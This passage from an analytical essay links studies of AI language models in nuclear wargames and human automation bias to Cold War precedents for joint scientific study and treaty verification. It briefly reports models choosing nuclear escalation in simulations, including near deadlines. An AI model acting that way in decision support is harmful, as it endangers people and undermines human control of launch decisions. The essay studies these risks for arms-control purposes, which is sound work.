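None of these results shows how people would behave. Payne did not have human teams play the same game, and he suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), comes closest to linking AI and human behaviour. In its AI simulations, nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional conventional war rather than when the state itself was collapsing, which fits GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline. The author reports reaching similar conclusions from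 tabletop exercises, but the two sets of conclusions are not independent evidence because the same person drew both.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armed forces deployed such models today, since no method can verify that a model won't escalate catastrophically. That goes too far, because a rule that keeps software out of launch decisions doesn't depend on predicting what the software would do. The argument is much stronger against a rule that would allow only "non-escalatory" decision aids, because GPT-5.2 could have passed a test in one kind of crisis and failed it in another.

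### How people treat advice from software

If humans keep the final decision, much depends on how they treat a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting software that is reliable enough to trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser was described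 as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident and that more familiarity corrects this. The pattern partly resembles the one Horowitz later predicted for armed forces as they gain experience with AI, but the survey compared different people at one point in time and did not track how individuals changed as they learned.

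Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice as well as those misled by bad advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement. More background in AI seemed to help people use advice well. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's suggestions rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

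Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. But *What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the public and found that the military group had better-calibrated views of AI and less automation bias. Surveys of the public may therefore overstate the danger from officers with relevant training. The study also points out that senior leaders, as well as individual operators, can be a source of danger. They could adopt a flawed system and build their procedures around it, and a well-calibrated officer might then have little chance to object.

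### How people read a rival's automation

Much less evidence exists on how people interpret an adversary's use of AI. Payne cites a 2025 survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A machine set to retaliate might carry out a threat that a leader might back down from at the last moment. RAND's players seem to have used similar reasoning when they changed their autonomy settings to show resolve.

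If the effect is real, it gives governments a reason to automate besides the one Horowitz emphasises, the fear of losing their second-strike capability. Even a state with safe submarines might automate to make its threats more believable. But a rival can't see an autonomy setting, because it is software. By Fearon's reasoning, a government that wanted its rival to believe it had handed control to a machine would have to reveal something about its command system or visibly accept a risk. A survey leaves out the hardest part, convincing the rival, because the researcher can tell participants that the system is automated.

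### Could rivals run these experiments together?

Much of this work can be done without secret information. Lamparth and colleagues published their materials and code, except for information that would compromise their players' privacy, and Payne published his code and results. Researchers in Beijing could repeat either study without asking for access. In a joint experiment, American and Chinese researchers would agree on the design and recruit participants from both countries, and neither side could dismiss the results as the other's propaganda. Unofficial US–China dialogues could provide a setting for it.

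Suppose researchers from two rival states design a wargame with two fictional nuclear powers and a missile-warning program. In every game, the program reports an attack that isn't happening. Some teams have five minutes to respond and others have fifteen. For some teams, a second, independent system must confirm an alarm before it counts. Each country recruits its own teams, half to lead one fictional state and half to lead the other. The researchers decide how to score and analyse the games before the first one begins.

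Such a study could show whether people use extra minutes to check the alarm or only to prepare a larger strike. It could also show whether participants from the two countries interpret the same move the same way, for instance whether both see switching a weapon to automatic as a warning or as preparation for an attack. A study in one country cannot answer this second question. Horowitz and Kahn showed that the same military task can be given to Americans, Russians and Chinese, though their Russian and Chinese samples included only urban adults.

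The first practical difficulty would be recruiting enough players. Researchers would need about 93 teams in each of two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in launches from 50 to 30 per cent of games at the usual significance level. With teams as large as those of Lamparth and colleagues, that means more than 800 people. Serving officials who know about nuclear command are scarce and busy, and their governments would worry about what they might reveal.

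That worry is reasonable even if every weapon in the game is imaginary, because an officer's choices may reflect real training. If 70 per cent of one country's officers fired after a single ambiguous alarm and only 30 per cent of the other's did, each military would learn something about how the other might behave, and perhaps how to provoke or deceive it. The questions players ask could also reveal what information they normally expect to have, and the choice of scenario may show what a government fears.

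Players who know that a rival is watching also have what Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent. Officials might act tougher than they are to discourage a future attack, or calmer to make their country's software look safe. Either would make the data unreliable and undermine the diplomacy. Students, academics and retired officers have fewer secrets and less reason to pose, but the military academy study suggests that they may not respond as serving officers would.

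Organisers could reduce the exposure by removing names and publishing only totals. But if each government collected its own totals, its rival would have to trust that it had not changed them. A neutral host could collect both sets of answers and publish one combined result, but this would hide the differences between the two countries, which are among the main reasons to run the study jointly. Organisers could sensibly start with questions that need only a combined answer, such as whether a second warning system reduces mistaken launches.

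Publicly available language models raise fewer of these problems because testing them reveals no national secrets. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) already covers arms control as well as escalation. Rival states could agree on a set of tests, run them together on public models, and then run them privately on their own military systems. Each state could find and fix dangerous behaviour without revealing how its systems had performed. The public results would not certify any military model, because its training and instructions might differ, but they could show which conditions, such as deadlines, are worth testing.

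A joint experiment could also make restraint harder. If it confirmed that automated nuclear threats are more credible, both governments would learn that automation might bring an advantage in a crisis, along with a greater risk of accidental war. They would then need an enforceable limit, as in the second version of the game of learning.

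## Historical cases of rivals studying a weapon's effects together

American and Soviet scientists did something like these joint experiments during the Cold War. They worked out together how to detect nuclear tests, argued about whether missile defences would speed up the arms race, and measured explosions at each other's test sites. American officials also publicised the idea of a lock to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side showed the other how its warheads worked.

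### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Fear of radioactive fallout built support for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and monitoring later, arguing that inspectors would spy, while the United States wanted monitoring first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists meet to work out how to detect violations. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed a month later. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Moscow expected the experts to prepare a treaty that was already coming, while Washington expected them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

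Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans from their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

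The conference accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations. Western scientists wanted five stations to record a clear first movement for each event. They estimated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained and might need on-site inspection.

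Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, describes what each side was willing to share. When the Soviet delegation presented theoretical ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real nuclear tests. They showed that the true ranges were much shorter, and the Soviet delegation accepted the correction. Soviet scientists relied mainly on theory and offered little data of their own. They also resisted methods that could help foreign intelligence, such as sampling flights and radio instruments. They eventually accepted flights by a country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, and the principle of inspection.

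Many of the Americans arrived at the meeting believing that Moscow wanted a system it could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he spoke to changed their mind, partly because the Soviet delegation pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch very small explosions. He predicted that Moscow would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than risk being caught in a secret test. It openly resumed testing in 1961, though it had obviously been preparing for some time.

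### How new data undid the agreement

In January 1959 American diplomats told Soviet diplomats that new underground tests suggested the Geneva estimates were too optimistic. The proposed network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than the 5 kilotons estimated at Geneva. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would study ways to evade it.

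Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 to examine the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they drew opposite conclusions from the same explosions. The table gives their estimates, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between magnitude and yield | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
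| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |

Much of the difference came from which readings each side included. Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and the Americans kept them. Each side had an arguable scientific case, but every scientist's position matched his nationality. Simply supporting or opposing a ban doesn't explain this, because Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported arms control, presented the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

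This disagreement fits poorly with Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. The two delegations had the same seismic records and largely the same uncertainty, but their governments wanted different answers. The Soviet Union would have to admit more foreign inspectors if more earthquakes looked like explosions.

Monitoring turned out to be much easier than Romney had claimed. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s, seismologists estimated that about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The first-movement test proved unreliable, but researchers found that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions of similar size. One group published this result in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. Cavities were also harder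 to build than the theory implied. American engineers budgeted $3.2 million for one to hold an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the division the experts had identified in 1958. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own monitoring, and allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

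Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. Better data would have removed one objection, but others had little to do with science. In February 1959 the talks were deadlocked over who would staff the control posts, according to Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*, a contemporary newspaper report. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered two or three. American military chiefs also would not support even the limited treaty without an extensive underground testing programme.

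The talks failed, but they led the American government to increase its funding of seismology more than thirtyfold and set up a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Later negotiators therefore had far better evidence, much of it collected outside the country they wanted to monitor.

### Missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing systems to shoot down incoming missiles. The Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to President Johnson, reports that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy one around Moscow. Many American scientists thought such systems would be useless, because an attacker could defeat them with simple countermeasures such as light decoys, which travel through space on the same path as a heavy warhead. They also thought the systems could do harm, because a country that feared for its ability to retaliate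 would build more missiles, and both sides would spend more money without becoming safer.

They put this argument to Soviet scientists in private talks, including the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on science and world affairs that began in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* describes conversations in 1964 in which the Americans proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. Two of the Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both men also appear in the National Security Archive's record of a smaller US–Soviet meeting, where the American agenda included technologies that could destabilise the strategic balance. The American group included Henry Kissinger, who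 later negotiated with Moscow as Nixon's national security adviser.

The American government made its own attempt in June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Benjamin Read's official summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, shows that they made little progress. McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and kept treating the American proposal as a limit on defences alone even after Johnson had corrected him. He also wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first.

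McNamara may have failed to persuade Kosygin partly because other people were present. In a letter to the secretary of state (National Security Archive, 1967), an American diplomat in Moscow reported a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, and said McNamara had been much more convincing when he spoke privately with Dobrynin. He also hinted at a long debate within the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement used technical arguments. Diplomats could not answer these arguments, but scientists such as Artsimovich could.

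But Kosygin probably knew the basic argument before Glassboro. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record of talks in London that February. According to these notes, Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other to build new offensive weapons. He called missile defences very costly and said he did not want to develop them. He still disliked the American position, because he thought the money saved on defences would go into offensive missiles.

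The Vietnam War and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed formal talks. But by 1972, the Soviet Union had accepted strict limits on missile defences in the ABM Treaty.

### Learning or self-interest?

The best-known account of how ideas produced this change is *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler. He described American arms control specialists as an "epistemic community", a group of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and policy goals. He argued that they developed the main ideas of arms control in the late 1950s, gained influence in Washington under Kennedy, and passed the ideas to Soviet scientists and officials through contacts such as the Pugwash conferences.

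Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Learning and U.S.–Soviet Security Regimes* (1987) distinguishes simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose better means towards the same goal. A Soviet decision to drop missile defence because decoys would defeat it would be an example. In complex learning, a government sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities, as the Soviet government would have done if it decided it was safer when the United States could also retaliate.

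The objection is that costs and interests explain the treaty without any change of ideas. Kosygin had complained about the cost in 1967. A 1968 commentary, reproduced in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), argued that Soviet leaders were willing to negotiate only because they felt equal to the United States. In 1969 the US Senate approved a missile defence system by a single vote, which gave Moscow a reason to limit a competition it might lose.

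These explanations are strong, but missile defence is a bad investment only if an opponent can defeat it cheaply, and a government needs technical judgement to know that. The scientists could supply this judgement without revealing secrets, because it rested on general physics. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that the unofficial talks were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but that the two sides might have reached a treaty without the talks.

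The evidence is stronger for simple learning than for complex learning. The Soviet Union kept its missile defence system around Moscow, as the treaty allowed, and went on to build missiles that threatened American silos. A government that valued its rival's ability to retaliate would have had little reason to build them. Some Soviet scientists, however, still held to the American argument. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* reports that after President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a group of them wrote to remind American colleagues what they had taught in the 1960s and ask if they had changed their minds.

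The personal accounts need some caution because most come from participants who believed in the work. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann remembered the case against city defences catching on "a little bit in both governments", but he also misdated the 1967 Glassboro summit to 1965.

### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to stop anyone without the code from setting it off. In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy such devices for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His government worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", as the National Security Archive puts it.

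The US government made the general idea public almost at once. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed American precautions against unauthorised use in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American officials and scientists reportedly also explained the idea to Soviet contacts, though what they said in private is less clear. The Americans kept the circuits and codes secret because these could have helped an enemy bypass or disable the locks.

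A government has reason to want its enemy to have this safety device too. Suppose, for example, that each side has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unauthorised launch each year, and locks reduce that to 1 in 10,000. If neither side has locks, the total risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. If only the United States has them, the risk is still 0.11 per cent, nearly all of it from Soviet weapons. If both sides have them, it falls to 0.02 per cent. The locks would not help the Soviet Union win a war, so sharing the idea gives away little. However, a government with locks might feel safe enough to spread its weapons more widely or keep them on higher alert, which would cancel some of the benefit.

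There is little evidence that American advice changed Soviet practice. *Warsaw Pact*, an article based on East European archives, finds that the Cuban missile crisis influenced the alliance's arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, but warns that the most important documents are still in Moscow. Soviet leaders had their own good reasons to want tight control after Cuba. Even the United States adopted the locks slowly, and some of its tactical weapons still lacked them in 1974.

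### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but years later neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure yields. Rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give the later formulas relating magnitude (M) to yield in kilotons (Y) as M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the Soviet site. By the Soviet formula, an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew that they had to correct for the rock but disagreed about how much, so a Soviet test within the limit could look like a violation.

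At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed on an experiment to help settle the question. Each country would explode a nuclear device at its own site while scientists from both measured the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

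The American team's preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole near the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. Scientists could calculate the yield from this speed without learning how the device worked. Each side could also compare this result with distant seismic readings of the same explosion.

The exchange still exposed a good deal about Soviet testing. One American told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nevada A-Blast Set*, that his side had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before. Once seismologists know the true yield of one explosion at a site, they can correct their estimates of earlier explosions there, so the Soviet Union gave away information about its past tests as well as the one in September. It could accept this more easily because the treaty already limited yields and accurate readings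 would help clear it of false accusations.

On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared in another statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But the two governments then agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making this possible. Better relations under Gorbachev must also have helped, since the leaders had agreed to co-operate before the scientists began.

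Private scientists were doing similar work. In spring 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences sponsored a seismic experiment in Nevada. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*, the experiment tested whether high-frequency waves could help distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes and mining explosions.

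### What made joint study possible, and whether AI qualifies

The successful studies were about general physics. Seismic waves, shock waves and decoys behave the same way for every country, so each side could check the other's reasoning at home. AI research meets this condition only partly, because a finding about a public model may not hold for a military one, or even for the same model after an update. Findings about people, such as how much time an officer needs to check an alarm, are more stable.

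The scientists also used methods that they could explain without revealing secrets. AI researchers can do the same when they use published tests and public models, but not when they study the secret systems of companies or armed forces. An AI safety method may also be harder to share than a nuclear lock. The lock only prevents a weapon from working without permission, whereas a technique that makes a model follow orders more reliably could make it a better weapon.

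The third condition was access to leaders. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists with contacts abroad sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Access didn't guarantee agreement, since the scientists who quarrelled in 1959 also had access. AI experts can reach political leaders today, but many of them work for companies that would gain or lose from a limit. A government may discount their advice for that reason, just as Soviet scientists distrusted Latter because he had published his opposition to a test ban.

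The 1959 dispute suggests that rivals should also agree on instruments and rules for handling data before they know the results. The Soviet delegation dismissed the new American readings partly because they came from a different type of seismograph than the one specified in 1958. Researchers could agree on such rules for AI fairly easily.

Repeating the 1988 experiment with military AI would be much harder. The visiting scientists needed one main number, the yield, and could measure it from outside the device. To learn whether a missile-warning program makes dangerous mistakes, visitors would have to feed it many different signals and observe its responses, which would also show them how to fool it.

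## Historical cases of arms limits and the secrets they exposed

In 1988, two governments whose relations were improving invited each other's scientists to measure their explosions. But under a treaty that relies on inspectors, the host has to let them in year after year, even when it thinks it may soon be at war with their country. Rivals have tried several ways of limiting weapons, some of which required no visits.

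| Case | What it restricted | How states checked | What checking exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships | Spies and newspapers | Nothing new | Held until the mid-1930s |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | UN inspectors | How the regime protected its leader | Obstruction, then war |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Little new | Launcher numbers levelled off, but warheads multiplied |
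| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors and satellites | Some details of permitted missiles | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Data exchanges, inspectors and satellites | How many warheads individual missiles carried | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Nothing | A huge secret Soviet programme |
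| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | Crews watching each other | Nothing new | Outlasted the Cold War |

### Warships between the world wars

In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, an arms limit is possible only if a rival can check compliance from outside, or if inspections would expose few other secrets. They test this on the arms talks between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq. They calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. But the United States took part in all three, so these cases may be a poor guide to other rivals, such as India and Pakistan.

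The great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty saw no need to inspect foreign navies to count their ships or check the size of their guns, because it expected to hear soon about any new battleship. A navy could hide small breaches of the tonnage limits, but these mattered little.

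Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Conscription caused a similar problem for armies, since it gave a country trained men who did not appear in any count of serving soldiers. Limits on either would have needed inspections, which British and French officials believed could work because the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War. They were probably too confident, since in the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

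Britain opposed inspections because they would expose its military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little Britain could do to keep that promise. American officials worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

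*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues instead that states use arms control to pursue disarmament, stability or their own advantage, and often all three at once. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted fortified bases as well as battleships, making attacks across the Pacific harder. It also limited Japan to six tons of warships for every ten allowed to the United States or Britain.

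In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman reply that they found little evidence in British and American records that the powers chose which arms to restrict out of concern to limit offensive weapons. Every government claimed that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. This answers the argument about stability well, but it doesn't explain the ratio. A naval treaty was possible because ships were easy to count, but its terms depended on the states' relative power. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave because it no longer accepted an inferior position, and better monitoring would not have changed its mind.

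### Iraq and its inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that had already stopped.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had put its own people on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to co-ordinate with coup plotters. One organisation, the Special Security Office, both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his protection. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved this office, the presidential palaces or similar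 sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are strong evidence that fear of exposure shaped Iraq's behaviour, but there are other explanations for the failure. American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam had wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did prove this at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, which gave it more access than any government would agree to in a treaty.

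Iraq had also given good reason for suspicion. It hid most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and it planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions ended. Outsiders saw only the obstruction, which would have looked much the same whether Saddam was hiding weapons or protecting himself.

### Limits that satellites could check

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Inspectors would pick up "collateral" information about economic conditions, training and the maintenance of equipment. The CIA expected the United States to learn more of this than it revealed, because Soviet society was so closed. In 1963 American analysts thought Moscow's main fear was that inspectors would find targets for an attack on its nuclear forces.

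In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its armed forces, so its refusals elsewhere were not simply a matter of principle. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look unreasonable. Counting rejected proposals would therefore overstate how often fear of spying prevented an agreement.

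Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to stop the growth of missile forces. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that the inspections would not be in their interest either. In 1972 the two countries signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, which capped missile launchers without inspections. By then satellites could reliably count silos and missile submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

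Satellites were probably necessary for the 1972 agreement, but comparing it with the freeze proposed in 1964 can't show that they were sufficient. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up, so a cap was also much more favourable to it.

The 1972 ABM Treaty relied on satellites for verification, since the missile-defence sites and radars it restricted were large and slow to build. It also banned states from interfering with national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or deliberately hiding things from them, which made concealment itself a violation. If a state saw its rival cover a radar site, it could object to the cover without proving what was underneath.

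Around 1980 the Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside its territory. It also broke the later SALT II agreement by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and encrypting data from missile tests. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that neither agreement collapsed as a result, and that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated new treaties before Moscow dealt with the violations in 1989. The two countries had set up a joint commission to discuss such complaints. The radar also took years to build, which gave them time to argue, whereas a state that discovered a forbidden software update might have only days to settle the dispute.

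### Why multiple warheads escaped control

SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. By 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each at a different target. A limit of 1,000 launchers could therefore allow 1,000 warheads or 3,000, and a silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one warhead or three.

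The number of warheads on each missile matters for stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy only 500 of the other side's missiles. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first.

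Inspectors had to look inside the nose of a missile to count its warheads. During the 1964 freeze talks, American officials had warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal the characteristics of their warheads and of the devices that helped them get past missile defences. Banning flight tests would have required less access, because radar and other sensors can detect a missile releasing several re-entry vehicles.

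Both secrecy and the pursuit of advantage stood in the way of a ban on missiles with independently targetable warheads. In 1970 the United States proposed banning tests and deployment, with inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such a missile, proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. Each proposal suited the country that made it, and the United States was reluctant to give up its lead. This fits the argument about advantage better than Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrecy.

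### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of these missiles moved on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not confirm that they were all gone.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and might use it to study stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

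The final treaty allowed inspections at listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the banned SS-20. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner to check the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

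Soviet leaders had also become less afraid of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame." The politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that Moscow had reassessed how much harm inspections would do. But inspections also gave Gorbachev more control over his generals, so the change of leader may have contributed as much to the treaty as the scanner did.

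The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might have settled the dispute.

### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, went further than the INF Treaty by letting inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives its limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which inspectors would have found much harder to count.

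Under START I, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that New START was the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers. The treaty also gave every missile a unique identifier so that inspectors could track it from place to place.

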